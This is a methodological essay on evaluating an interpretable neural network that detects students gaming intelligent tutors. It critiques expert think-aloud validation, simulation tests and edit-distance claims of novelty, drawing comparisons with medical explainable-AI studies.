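The form of the filters also limits what the network can learn. It can find new combinations of features that an expert helped to define, across at most three actions, but it cannot create new features. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that many applications will not have such carefully designed features.

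### From 102,400 filters to 132 patterns

With 2,048 filters in each of 50 eras, training produced 102,400 filters. Pinto and Paquette narrowed them down in four steps:

| Step | Filters left |
|---|---|
| Keep filters with precision above 0.3 | 25,981 |
| Remove duplicates | 1,359 |
| Remove filters that a more general one makes redundant | 210 |
| Choose the set for the final model | 132 |

A filter can pass the precision threshold even if more than two-thirds of the clips it matches are not gaming. But only about 6% of all the clips are gaming, so a clip matched by a filter at the threshold is still about five times as likely to be gaming as a clip chosen at random.

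Only about 5% of the filters that passed were unique. Filters with adequate precision carried over from one era to the next and Pinto and Paquette saved them again, so the duplicates do not show that the network independently rediscovered each pattern many times. They also suspect that the constraints were too restrictive and led training back to the same solutions.

Some filters were redundant. For example, one required a help request followed by a wrong answer, and another also required the wrong answer to resemble an earlier one. Every clip that matches the longer filter also matches the shorter one, so the longer filter cannot change any prediction. Pinto and Paquette therefore kept the shorter one. This simplifies the model, but an expert might have found the longer version more convincing.

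In the last step, they ranked the 210 patterns by precision on the training clips, which averaged 0.610. They then calculated kappa on the validation clips for the best pattern alone, the best two, and so on, and used the results to choose the top 132. Searching through so many candidates tends to keep some patterns that fit by chance.

Some of the 132 patterns may not change any predictions, because others match all the same clips. Several are very similar, and 13 pairs differ in only two cells. The first premise holds for all of them in the sense that a match always produces the label "gaming", but an expert can't tell from this how often a pattern changes a prediction.

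On the held-out clips, the network's results compare with those of the expert's 13 patterns as follows:

| | Network | Expert patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.319 | 0.330 |
| Precision | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Recall | 0.422 | 0.528 |

The expert patterns would have caught about 69 gaming clips and raised about 155 false alarms, while the network's would have caught about 55 and raised about 115. The difference in kappa is too small to mean much with so few gaming clips, but the two sets of patterns balance missed gaming against false alarms differently.

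Pinto and Paquette attribute this to the length of the learned patterns, which require an average of 12 features each, compared with 4.9 for the expert's three-action patterns. Longer patterns match fewer clips, so the network needs many more of them to reach a similar result. They are also harder to read, because an expert who can attend to about four items at once will not easily keep twelve in mind. The penalty on the number of 1s was supposed to prevent such long patterns.

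Making the network readable may also have made it somewhat less accurate. Pinto and Paquette cite an earlier model, an ensemble of simple classifiers that used features based on the expert's knowledge, which reached a kappa of 0.376 on the same test set. The readable network still did better than a machine-learning model built without that knowledge, which reached only 0.218.

### Whether people can predict what the network will do

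If people understand an explanation, they should be able to use it to predict the model's behavior. In forward simulation, they see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what change to the input would change it.

Pinto and Paquette designed a questionnaire with both tasks for an early version of the network. The questionnaire shows a clip beside the filters. For forward simulation, participants say whether the network would label the clip as gaming and, if so, which filter matches. For counterfactual simulation, they are given several possible changes to the clip, such as adding a certain feature to the second action, and choose the one that would reverse the label. They also rate their confidence in each answer. Pinto (2024) planned to give the tasks to experts and non-experts, compare the groups' accuracy, and measure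 how much participants agreed with one another.

In the dissertation, Pinto reports that education researchers could accurately predict the network's outputs and identify how to change them, regardless of their expertise in machine learning. He considers this strong evidence that the explanations are faithful and intelligible.

The network's design already guarantees that a complete match produces the label, and participants in the forward task make the same comparison by hand. Their success therefore mainly shows that they can understand and follow the rule.

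The questionnaire also replaces the feature names with codes from v01 to v24. This stops participants from relying on their own ideas about gaming, so correct answers have to come from the filters or from luck. But it also makes plausibility impossible to assess, as Pinto and Paquette acknowledge, and a participant could answer every question correctly without understanding what the model is for. An expert in an interview reads named features and may understand the pattern differently.

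A simulation test that used the names would need to measure what people could predict without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test. The predictor first sees an input, the model's answer and a changed input, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then receives the explanation and predicts again. Any improvement is due to the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar design with both people and language models as predictors. A gaming expert could probably guess many of a detector's labels from experience, so only the improvement would show that the patterns had helped.

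Explanations can fail this kind of comparison. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), AI agents predicted how a language model's behaviour would change if someone edited its prompt. Some agents saw only the transcript of the original exchange, while others could also make up to five calls to a tool that interprets the model's internal activity, such as a sparse autoencoder. According to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a summary of the same research, the agents with these tools predicted no better than those with only the transcript.

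### Readable patterns can still be hard to check

Questionnaire participants compare filters with one clip at a time. Experts have a harder task when they judge whether a pattern indicates gaming, because they must consider all the clips that could match it, including those of honest students.

People do poorly on a similar task with formal rules. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested 55 adults on signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Each participant received ten sets of rules for an agent in a simple grid game, each with a map, and judged whether every path that obeyed the rules would win. Winning meant reaching a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. Participants were right 65% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%.

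Participants who had to construct example paths before answering spent about twice as long on the task as the others, but their scores were not significantly better. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference either. In an earlier experiment that Hurley and colleagues cite, participants scored below 50%, and experts in formal methods did only slightly better than novices, although their expertise made them considerably more confident.

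The gaming patterns are simpler than these rules, which contained 43 to 97 symbols, often nested. A filter is a list of features that must all be present. But checking either one requires looking for a counterexample. To show that a set of rules was unsafe, a participant had to find a path that obeyed the rules and still lost. Similarly, an expert who judges a pattern to be a poor sign of gaming has to think of a student who matches it while making an honest attempt.

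Checking the whole model by hand would be harder still. To confirm that the network would not flag a clip, a person would have to compare it with 132 filters in five positions each, or 660 comparisons. A computer can do this instantly. It can also list every recorded clip that matches a given pattern, so an expert could look for honest students among real examples instead of imagining them.

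## The interview in which an expert judges each pattern

Pinto and colleagues planned an interview in which the expert would first think aloud about whether each learned pattern made sense, and then give an overall impression of the model, including its accuracy and interpretability. The interviewer would also ask whether and how such a model could inform theories of learning or improve researchers' understanding of gaming.

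The expert's view of the model's accuracy adds little, since the held-out clips measure accuracy better than anyone could by reading filters. The question about theory is more useful. An expert who thinks a pattern shows something new about gaming should be able to name a belief about students that it changes. If they can't, they may only have found nothing in the pattern to object to.

### The reported result

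The interview became the last of three studies in Pinto's dissertation. He writes in the abstract that the expert confirmed "the majority" of the patterns. The abstract does not include the number of patterns the expert saw or approved, or the reasons for the rejections.

If the expert judged all 132 patterns, the "majority" in the abstract could mean that they approved anything from 67 to 131. If they approved 67, they rejected 65 patterns, each of which is enough on its own to make the network label a clip as gaming. If they approved 131, readers might wonder whether the expert would have approved whatever pattern they were shown.

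Pinto describes the person he interviewed only as a subject-matter expert, but any earlier role in the research would affect how to interpret that person's approval. If the expert had labelled the clips, the network would have learned its patterns by imitating the expert, so the approval would partly show the expert's own consistency. If the expert had helped write the 13 earlier patterns, they would know best what the list left out but would also have a stake in the comparison's outcome. Someone who had done neither would give the most independent verdict but may be hard to find. The labels come from work by Baker and de Carvalho, who later wrote the study behind the 13 patterns with Paquette, and Paquette supervised the dissertation.

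Medical researchers have more experts to choose from. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) asked oncologists to think aloud about a system that predicts whether lung cancer will return after treatment. They invited 20 and 11 agreed, but they excluded one from the analysis because that person had helped develop the model. Excluding people for that reason might leave nobody to interview in a specialism as small as gaming.

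### What "makes sense" means

An expert who is asked "Does this pattern make sense?" might consider whether a student who is gaming could behave this way, or whether a student who behaves this way is probably gaming. The answers can differ a great deal because students aren't gaming in most clips.

Suppose a pattern occurs in 30% of gaming clips and 5% of the others. It is six times as common in gaming clips, so an expert who pictures a student gaming will recognise the behaviour at once. But if 60 of every 1,000 clips are gaming, the pattern will match 18 of those and 47 of the other 940, so nearly three-quarters of the clips it flags would be false alarms.

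The interviewer can remove the ambiguity by asking how many out of ten clips that fit the pattern the expert would expect to be gaming. The researchers can then compare the answer with the pattern's measured precision. Among the 210 patterns from which Pinto and Paquette chose their final set, precision on the training clips ranged from 0.302 to 1.0, which is enough variation for a good judge to detect. If an expert's estimates are unrelated to the measured values, the expert may still be right about some patterns, but the researchers would have reason to ask what the estimates are based on.

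### Asking for reasons

The second premise of the argument was that experts state their real reasons. Much of the evidence for this comes from people who did not have to explain their thoughts. Pinto and colleagues, however, wanted explanations, and having to explain can change how a person does the task.

Having to give a reason may change an expert's judgment in either direction. The expert may notice that an honest student would do the same thing. But an expert who can easily think of stories about students may talk themselves into approving a pattern that at first seemed odd.

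The interview benefits from the task being unfamiliar. Hardly anyone has practised reading lists of binary features, unlike coding clips, so an expert has to work through a pattern slowly and is less likely to leave out steps when thinking aloud. The transcript may therefore be a good record of how the expert understood the pattern, even if it is a poor guide to how the same expert spots gaming in a real log.

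Anjara and colleagues tried to teach their participants the difference between a thought and an analysis of a thought. Before the main session, each oncologist practised by reporting what had gone through their mind while choosing shoes that morning. The researchers then told them which of their statements were thoughts and which were analyses. "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes" counted as a thought. Saying that they had decided on brown shoes because rain would not mark them counted as an analysis. Both statements give a reason, but the first is part of making the decision and the second looks back on it. The exercise was imperfect because the oncologists had chosen their shoes hours earlier and had to reconstruct even the "thoughts" from memory.

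The distinction also applies to gaming. An expert who says "She skipped the message, so she isn't reading" may be reasoning towards a verdict, while one who says "I approved it because she skipped the message" is making a claim about what produced the verdict. Researchers can assess whether skipping the message is a good reason for the approval without assuming that it caused the approval.

It helps to separate the stages of the interview. The expert can first read the pattern aloud and say whatever comes to mind, then give a verdict, and only then be asked for reasons. After that, the expert can change the verdict. The researchers keep both verdicts to see how often explaining changed the judgement, and they keep the unprompted remarks separate from the answers to "why". Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) make a similar recommendation from experience in *Which explanations do clinicians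 prefer?*. They showed clinicians three explanations of each prediction and asked only at the end whether they agreed with the prediction, so they could not tell what any single explanation had contributed. They advise future researchers to record the decision before and after each explanation.

### Judging a pattern or judging clips

The expert in the 2014 study reasoned aloud about actual sequences of student actions. An expert who judges a learned pattern doesn't see the problem, the answers, or what the student did before and after. The pattern "a wrong answer similar to the previous one" could describe 24 followed by 25 or 7x + 3 followed by 7x − 3, and the expert would probably interpret those differently.

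The expert can also misread a pattern, because people who read a list of events usually assume that nothing else happened. Unless the interviewer explains that the other features may vary, and checks that the expert understands this, the expert may approve a narrower pattern than the one the network uses. The problem is worse for long patterns. The longest learned patterns contain 18 required features, while none of the 13 expert patterns contains more than seven.

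An interviewer could show the expert the clips that match a pattern, with their labels hidden, and ask the expert to code each one while thinking aloud. This would return the expert to a familiar task, much like the one in 2014. But the expert may label a matching clip as gaming for a reason unrelated to the pattern. A pattern covers at most three of a clip's five actions, and the expert may base the judgment on the others.

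Near misses can help test whether a pattern needs each of its features. A near miss is a clip that has all but one of the features the pattern requires, such as the taxi clip if the student had read the error message before entering 24 again. If the expert judges the matching clips to be gaming but not the near misses, the missing feature probably matters. If the expert judges both the same way, the network may have learned to require a detail that is irrelevant to gaming.

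The interviewer may have few clips to show the expert for a given pattern. The precision and recall that Pinto and Paquette report for the training clips imply that the network flagged about 425 of them, using 132 patterns. Several patterns can match the same clip, so these totals don't determine how many clips each pattern matched. Some patterns probably matched only a handful, and a precision of 1.0 means less when it is based on only two clips.

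A sensible compromise is to show the expert the abstract pattern first, ask for a verdict, and then show a few matching clips and near misses. If the expert approves the pattern but then calls half of the matching clips honest, both the expert and the researchers have evidence that the pattern also picks up honest behavior.

### Order, prompts and "I cannot tell"

Bergomi and colleagues' study shows how the order of the cases can complicate the results. Ten clinicians each saw ten COVID-19 patients, with a model's prediction of whether each patient needed to be in hospital. The model was right about the first five and wrong about the last five. The researchers chose this order so that early mistakes would not turn the clinicians against the system. On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. Since only half of the predictions were right, the clinicians must have accepted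 at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones between them.

Bergomi and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on the system, which the run of correct predictions at the start may have encouraged. But a prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from the decision doctors made during the pandemic, and remarks in the interviews suggested that the misclassified patients were the harder, borderline ones. A clinician might reasonably have agreed with the model about those patients.

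Pinto and Paquette ranked their patterns by precision. An interviewer who followed that ranking would show the expert the most convincing patterns first, and the expert might have become more lenient before reaching the doubtful ones. Fatigue could instead make the expert stricter. A random order does not remove either effect, but it keeps them from varying with the quality of the patterns. Repeating about ten patterns later in the session, without telling the expert, would also show how often the expert gives the same verdict twice.

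The interviewer should say as little as possible while the expert is thinking. In Bergomi and colleagues' study, two of the ten clinicians thought aloud in their usual place of work, and the researcher did not intervene unless they fell silent for about ten seconds. When Anjara and colleagues showed the oncologist a new display, they said what it was and asked, "Can you tell me what you are thinking?" Unlike "Why do you think the network learned this?", that question does not suggest that the display makes sense or that there is a reason to find.

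The language of the interview also deserves attention. Bergomi and colleagues let their clinicians speak Italian. Anjara and colleagues held their sessions in English with doctors who worked in Spanish. Participants could answer in Spanish, and two did, but Anjara and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud in a second language may have limited what the others expressed.

An expert also needs to be able to say that they cannot judge a pattern. Suppose an expert approves 80 of the 132 patterns, rejects 20 and cannot judge 32. The approval rate is 61% of all the patterns, or 80% of those the expert felt able to judge. If the interviewer had insisted on a yes or no, and the expert had approved every pattern they were unsure about, the rate would have been 85%. The patterns an expert cannot judge are also worth studying, because a form of gaming that nobody has described could easily be among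 them.

### The cost in hours

At two minutes each, 132 patterns would take 4.4 hours, not counting breaks or closing questions. The two minutes are a guess, and the medical studies suggest the real figure could be much lower or much higher. Bergomi and colleagues' two clinicians, who had already read the patient's details, spent an average of 17 seconds on the simplest kind of explanation and a little over 30 on the most demanding. At 30 seconds a pattern, the interview would last 66 minutes. Anjara and colleagues' sessions took between 13 and 18 minutes and covered two patients. If each pattern took as long as one patient, the interview would last 14 to 20 hours.

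In *Designing Gamification Concepts for Expert Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Tasks*, Toussaint, Warsinsky and colleagues describe this kind of work as tedious, time-intensive and cognitively taxing, and say experts are hard to recruit for it. They reviewed 22 studies and interviewed seven people who work on explainable AI, and they see promise in using game elements, such as points and badges, to keep experts going. They also cite a warning that such features can damage the results of the evaluation. In these interviews, an expert who earned a point for each finished pattern would have a reason to rush through them.

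Showing fewer patterns is a safer remedy. With a random sample of 40, the interview would take 80 minutes at two minutes per pattern. If the expert approved 70% of the sample, the approval rate for the full set would probably be between about 58% and 82%. That is accurate enough to tell whether most of the patterns pass, but the expert would not have judged the other 92. Researchers looking for discoveries may prefer to choose patterns that resemble nothing in the expert baseline, or those that decide the label of many clips on their own. They would then have to report that the approval rate applies only to that selection.

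Most near-duplicates could be removed, since 25 pairs of patterns differ in only three cells and others differ in only two. A few pairs are worth keeping, with the two patterns in each shown about an hour apart. An expert who approves one pattern in a pair and rejects the other should be able to point to the cells that differ. If the expert's reasons concern features that both patterns share, the verdicts are probably not very stable.

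### One expert or several

If only one expert judges the patterns, researchers cannot tell whether a high approval rate reflects good patterns or a lenient judge. They need at least two people to judge some of the same material, and even then raw agreement can be misleading. If two judges each approve 90% of the patterns, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, Cohen's kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which means they agree only slightly more often than chance would predict.

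Clinicians have shown low agreement on a related task. For every case, Bergomi and colleagues had two clinicians rate how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide. No pair reached a weighted kappa of 0.4 for any kind of explanation. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences between ratings more than small ones. Each pair combined a specialist in emergency medicine with one in infectious diseases, which may explain some of the disagreement. People can also disagree about how helpful an explanation is while agreeing about the patient. Still, the ratings would have been quite different if only one member of each pair had taken part.

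Three specialists in programming education agreed far more often when they judged patterns in students' code. In *Pattern-based Knowledge Component Extraction from Student Code Using Representation Learning*, Hoq, Pandya and colleagues (2025) began with 47,764 Java submissions from 407 students. They used a neural network to find the fragments of code that mattered most to whether a program was correct, and sorted similar fragments into 50 clusters. For each cluster evaluated, a specialist judged whether the most central fragment was something beginners should learn, then compared ten other fragments with it.

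The three specialists independently rated the first tenth of the clusters and agreed perfectly on importance and on whether the fragments expressed the same idea. They then divided the rest among themselves. They judged all the central fragments to be important and found that about 342 of the 350 other fragments (97.7%) expressed the same idea as the central one. They gave the other fragments a mean similarity of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 4.

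These figures are less impressive than they look. A tenth of the clusters is only three or four. Since the specialists found every central fragment important, a rater who answered "important" each time without looking would have agreed with them perfectly. It was also easy to answer yes, because the clusters came from correct solutions to beginners' exercises, and beginners should learn most of what such solutions contain. Hoq and colleagues acknowledge that the high similarity was to be expected, since they had picked the fragments from around the middle of each cluster. They also evaluated only the 35 clusters on which students' error rates fell steadily with practice, leaving out four on which students had shown no learning and where a specialist's doubts might have been most informative.

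| Study | Experts | What each expert judged | Who thought aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto | 1 | Learned patterns of gaming | The expert, according to the 2024 plan |
| Anjara and colleagues | 10 | A prediction and its explanation for 2 patients | All ten |
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 | Predictions for 10 patients, with 3 explanations each | Two of the ten |
| Hoq and colleagues | 3 | A share of 35 clusters, with 11 code fragments each | Nobody |

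None of these researchers had several experts think aloud about a large set of patterns. For the gaming network, three experts would need about 13 hours in total at two minutes per pattern. To save time, one expert could judge every pattern while two others judge the same random sample of about 30, which would take them an hour each. This would be enough to reveal serious disagreement, but not to settle whether any particular pattern is valid.

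### From transcript to evidence

Researchers code a transcript by dividing it into remarks and labeling each one by what it expresses. Anjara and colleagues derived their labels from the transcripts. Two researchers separately marked up half of the transcripts, compared their notes with a senior colleague, agreed on a scheme, and then coded all the transcripts together. They arrived at five themes, including how credible and how useful the oncologists found the system. This is a reasonable way to find out what people are thinking about, but because the two researchers did the final coding together, it doesn't show whether another pair would have applied the same labels.

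That matters more if the researchers mean to count things, such as how often an expert considered an honest student before approving a pattern. They would then need to fix the labels in advance, have two people apply them independently, and report kappa. It would also help to hide the verdicts from the coders, who might otherwise read more care into a remark that ended in a rejection. A scheme for the gaming interview might include these labels, shown here with invented remarks:

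| Remark | Label | What the researchers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "She only wants the last hint." | Motive | Check whether the expert inferred it or took it from the feature's name |
| "And she never goes back for more help." | Misreading | Explain again what a blank cell means, and ask for a new verdict |
| "Someone who misread the question would do this too." | Honest alternative | Look for such students among the matching clips |
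| "It's the guessing one again." | Resemblance | Compare the pattern with the one the expert has in mind |
| "I used to see this all the time." | Past experience | Ask when and where |

Interviewers often stop recruiting when new sessions no longer produce new themes, a point they call saturation. Anjara and colleagues judged that they had reached it after six oncologists, and interviewed the remaining four mainly to learn more about whether the system would suit everyday practice. Interviewers can use this rule to decide when they have heard enough kinds of reasons, but not when they have covered enough patterns, because each pattern needs its own verdict and the only interesting one may come late in the list.

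### What the spoken reasons add

The oncologists' remarks revealed a misunderstanding that ratings alone would have hidden. Seven of the ten reported that the explanations confused or misled them. From that figure alone, a developer might have simplified the layout, but the transcripts pointed to a more specific problem. The display explained each prediction by showing two or three similar patients, and some of the oncologists concluded that the prediction was based on only those patients, when the model had learned from more than 1,000. One objected that it is hard to predict a relapse from such a small sample, which is true but did not apply to this model. Anjara and colleagues report that they learned more from these short sessions than from several months of collecting requirements from clinicians.

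An expert's remarks about a gaming pattern could likewise show that the expert misread the pattern before rejecting it. They can also show which part of a pattern led the expert to approve it. Suppose the expert approves a pattern with twelve features but talks only about the rapid search for the last hint. The other eleven features may be irrelevant, and the expert may be approving something already on the list of 13. The interviewer can test this by showing the pattern again without the hint search.

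Some of the expert's reasons also imply predictions that researchers can check, which a rating of 4 out of 5 does not. For example, if the expert believes that students who are really trying rarely repeat an answer without reading the error message, such repeats should be rare in clips from students who later solve similar problems unaided.

Thinking aloud does not seem to make experts harder to convince, though there is little evidence. In the study by Bergomi and colleagues, the two clinicians who thought aloud each agreed with 90% of the predictions, slightly above the average for all ten clinicians. Each therefore accepted at least four of the five wrong predictions, although they generally spent enough time on those cases to have examined them properly.

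The remark about past experience complicates Pinto's conclusion. If an expert approves a pattern because "I used to see this all the time", that is about the best reason to think the pattern is valid, but it also shows that at least one person already knew about it.

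## When a pattern counts as new

A pattern that one expert remembers may still be new to everyone else, so a claim of novelty has to say whose knowledge it refers to. There are at least four ways for a pattern to be new:

- An *unlisted* pattern is missing from a particular written list, such as the 13 expert patterns.
- An *unstated* pattern is one that experts respond to when they judge cases, although they have never put it into words.
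- An *unknown* pattern is one that experts neither describe nor respond to.
- An *unpublished* pattern is missing from the research literature.

A sign of gaming could be missing from lists and publications even though everyone relevant knows about it, for example if every teacher in a school complains about it. A pattern could also be published but unknown to everyone who codes gaming, because the only paper that describes it is about something else.

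Pinto compared the approved patterns with the earlier expert model, so he showed that they were unlisted. Finding unlisted patterns is enough for someone building a detector, because a program can only apply a sign that somebody has spelled out. But he presents the result as a step towards knowledge discovery, which most readers would take to mean that the patterns were at least unstated and perhaps unknown.

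### What the gaming network could have found

The network learned to reproduce an expert's labels. If a pattern predicts those labels, and not by coincidence, the expert was probably responding to the pattern or to something that often accompanies it. So even a valid pattern may describe how the expert already recognises gaming rather than something the expert had missed.

If some students made deliberate errors to get a more useful message from the tutor, and the expert took these for honest mistakes, the expert would have labelled the clips "not gaming". Any filter that matched them would have increased the loss during training, so the network would have learned to classify these clips as not gaming too. The network was therefore least able to discover forms of gaming that the expert never noticed.

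There is a partial exception, because the expert could see details of a clip that the network could not, such as the answers themselves. If the expert reacted to one of these details, the network may have learned to use a different feature that often occurs alongside it. The expert might not recognize that feature as a sign of gaming, even though it would be standing in for one they do recognize.

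The network also cannot create new features, and an expert helped define the ones it has. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, expect their method of finding new hypotheses to add only modest value when the data consist of ready-made variables. Such variables already make sense to people, and researchers usually collect them because they suspect they matter. The gaming features fit this description closely.

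The list of 13 also omits some patterns the expert could state. Paquette, de Carvalho and Baker discarded candidate patterns that were rare, overlapped with others or were wrong too often. These are good reasons to leave a pattern out of a detector, but they don't show that the expert was unaware of it. The network may have learned some of the discarded candidates, because many of its patterns probably match only a few clips, and it could keep a pattern that was wrong more than two times in three. A fairer baseline would include the discarded candidates, with the reason for dropping each one.

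### Why distance is a poor measure of novelty

Pinto and Paquette compared the learned filters with the expert patterns by edit distance, which here is the number of cells that differ between two grids of 0s and 1s. The average distance was 13.5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. No learned filter was identical to an expert pattern, and the three closest pairs were 3 or 5 edits apart. Pinto and Paquette concluded that the filters differed quite significantly from the expert patterns.

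Much of that distance comes from the length of the filters. If one pattern requires *a* features, another requires *b*, and they share *k*, then

distance = *a* + *b* − 2*k*

The learned filters require 12.0 features on average and the three-action expert patterns 4.9. Even if every filter contained a complete expert pattern, the average distance would still be about 7. The remaining distance does reflect a real difference, since an average of 13.5 implies that a filter and an expert pattern typically share only one or two features. (This is approximate, because Pinto and Paquette had to reshape some of the expert patterns to fit the grid.)

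The formula also makes the filters look almost as different from each other as from the expert patterns, with an average distance of 12.9 edits between filters. But two filters with 12 features each share between five and six of them at that distance, or nearly half, while the expert patterns share about a third of theirs with a typical filter.

The average distance over all pairs can overstate novelty because the expert patterns differ from one another. One begins with searching for the bottom-out hint, and another involves no help at all. Written out as cells, these two are about seven edits apart. A filter that copied the first exactly would be 0 edits from the first and about 7 from the second, so the average would make an exact copy look partly original. The distance to the nearest expert pattern, which is 0 in this example, is more informative.

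The absence of exact copies is also weak evidence that the network's patterns are new. Some expert patterns have four actions, and a filter covers only three, so the network could not have learned them whole. Pinto and Paquette cut these patterns into overlapping three-action pieces for the comparison, but they acknowledge that the expert might no longer consider the pieces signs of gaming. The network's training also tended to produce long patterns, which may be why it did not reproduce the expert's short ones.

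The bigger problem is that edit distance measures how patterns look rather than which clips they match. One of the 13 expert patterns has five features. The table shows it beside an invented filter that adds seven more:

| Action | The expert pattern requires | The longer filter also requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help request; searching for bottom-out hint | Nothing |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | A guess; answer not tried before; same box |
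| 3 | Incorrect answer; similar to the last one | A guess; answer not tried before; same box; error message not read |

The two patterns are seven edits apart, further than the closest pairs Pinto and Paquette found. But the longer filter cannot flag any clip that the expert pattern misses.

A small distance can be just as misleading. Suppose a filter is the same as the expert pattern except that the answer in the second action is correct. This takes two edits, one to remove "incorrect" and one to add "correct". No clip of five actions can match both patterns, because the same answer cannot be both correct and incorrect, and the clip is too short for two separate matches. The new filter describes different behaviour, whether or not it is gaming. The student extracts an answer from the hints and then enters a similar one that is incorrect, perhaps in another box.

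### Counting the cases that known patterns miss

A better test is to set aside every clip that a known pattern already matches and ask what the learned pattern finds among the rest. Two counts are needed:

- new catches: gaming clips that match the learned pattern and no known pattern
- new false alarms: other clips that match the learned pattern and no known pattern

The 12-feature filter in the table scores zero on both. Pinto and Paquette checked for this kind of redundancy only among the learned filters. An obvious next step would be to check the filters against the expert patterns in the same way.

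Finding gaming clips that the expert patterns missed counts for little unless a learned pattern does so more often than chance. In the held-out data, the expert patterns leave around 1,946 clips unmatched, and about 61 of them (3%) are gaming. If a learned pattern matches ten of the unmatched clips and three are gaming, its success rate is about ten times the rate expected from random selection.

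The published totals don't show how the whole network would do on this test. The expert patterns caught 69 gaming clips and missed 61. The network caught about 55, and anywhere from none to all of those could be among the 61 that the expert patterns missed. Its precision, recall and kappa would be the same in every case. Anyone with the clips and both sets of patterns could count the overlap in a few minutes.

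Testing the patterns one by one would be harder. There are 132 patterns and only 61 missed gaming clips, so many patterns will detect none of them just because there are so few. It would make sense to group near-duplicate patterns and count the new clips each group detects, so that two almost identical patterns don't both get credit for the same clip.

The result also depends on how complete the baseline is. A candidate that Paquette, de Carvalho and Baker dropped because it overlapped with others would match few additional gaming clips, so leaving it out does little harm. But one that they dropped because it was rare could match gaming clips that the other patterns miss. If the network learned that pattern, it would count as new even though the expert had suggested it years earlier.

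Some patterns are informative even if they identify no gaming that known patterns miss. Suppose a known pattern matches 30 clips, but only 10 of them show gaming. A longer version matches 9 of the 30, and 8 of those show gaming. The longer version shows when the known pattern reliably indicates gaming. Researchers should report this as a refinement of existing knowledge, not as a new form of gaming.

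Passing the test shows that a pattern does something the list cannot, but not that the pattern was unknown. The expert marked those 61 clips as gaming even though none of the 13 patterns matches them, so the expert must usually have seen something in them that the list doesn't include. A pattern that picks out these clips may well describe what the expert saw.

### New to the literature

Medicine has a much larger written record to search than the study of gaming. *InterFeat* (Ofer, Linial and Shahaf, 2026) presents a program that looks for unpublished links between diseases and facts about patients. The data come from the UK Biobank, a health database, and cover about 370,000 adults and some 3,700 features, including blood measurements, medications and genetic risk scores. The program tries to predict whether a patient will later receive a diagnosis. Unlike a gaming label, a diagnosis does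 not come from an expert reading the same features, so the data could contain links that no physician has responded to.

Ofer and colleagues count a link as novel if the literature has not established it, or if the direction of the effect remains unsettled. A close relative of a known risk factor may not qualify. If researchers already know that cigarettes cause a disease, for example, a link with cigars is hardly a discovery. The program narrows the features down in four steps:

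1. It keeps features that help to predict the disease.
2. It removes those that a database of published findings already links directly to the disease.
3. It removes those that articles often mention together with the disease.
4. Language models rate the rest for novelty, plausibility and overall interest on a scale from 1 to 4.

Fewer than 80 features per disease remain at the end.

Four senior physicians, each with more than ten years of research experience, then rated 137 of the candidates for novelty, plausibility, utility and overall interest. The candidates concerned gout, gallstones, oesophageal cancer and heart attacks, and an expert on each disease rated those related to it. The physicians found 28% of the 137 candidates interesting overall, with 18% for gout, 30% for oesophageal cancer and 37% for gallstones.

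Ofer and colleagues compared the program's ratings with the physicians'. They reduced each rating to yes or no to calculate the percentages and used the full scale to calculate kappa.

| | Agreement on yes or no | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40% | Not given |
| Plausibility | 57% | 0.29 |
| Utility | 79% | −0.10 |
| Overall interest | 69% | 0.009 |

The language models rated everything except utility, which the program judged from statistics. On the full scale, agreement was clearly better than chance only for plausibility. Novelty had the lowest agreement on the yes-or-no comparison, where chance alone would give about 50%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the program, because the physicians mainly saw candidates it had already picked out as interesting, and there may have been more agreement about the thousands it rejected. Even so, a language model's judgment that a link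 is novel, made after two literature searches, is evidently a poor substitute for a specialist's.

A known link may look new because the written record is incomplete or hard to search. Ofer and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the databases can have this effect. A physician may also know of a link under another name, or consider it too obvious to publish.

Ofer and colleagues secretly added 35 features that the program had discarded as useless for prediction. The physicians gave these an average novelty rating of 2.82, compared with 2.78 for the real candidates. The physicians were not necessarily wrong, since a link that does not exist is also unlikely to appear in the literature. Calling a pattern new is therefore not evidence that it is true.

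Checking against prior knowledge made the program's suggestions more useful. For three of the diseases, the physicians judged the top 15 candidates from several methods. They found 14 of the 45 from the full program interesting, but only 1 of the 45 from ranking features by the size of their SHAP shares. The strongest predictors of a disease are often already well known. An interviewer who shows a gaming expert only the patterns with the highest precision may likewise end up showing mostly patterns the expert already knows.

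A claim that a pattern is unpublished needs a date, because the literature changes. Ofer and colleagues took features that had passed the first step and checked when each was first linked to the disease in the database of published findings. For gout, 274 features had a direct link, and 58 of these links (21%) first appeared after 2011, which was around when the patients joined the study. The share ranged from zero to 21% across eight diseases. These results suggest that health data can contain a link years before anyone publishes it. However, the 21% is a share of only the links that eventually appeared. The 58 are about 6% of the 920 gout features that the researchers could look up in the database. It would also help to know how often features that failed the first step later acquired a link.

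### New to the people who do the work

Ludwig and Mullainathan went beyond searching the literature by testing what people knew but had not stated. They studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained a neural network to predict these decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone. Judges' detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions and the quarter with the lowest. They stress that the network predicts what judges do, and they do not claim that a face reveals who will commit a crime.

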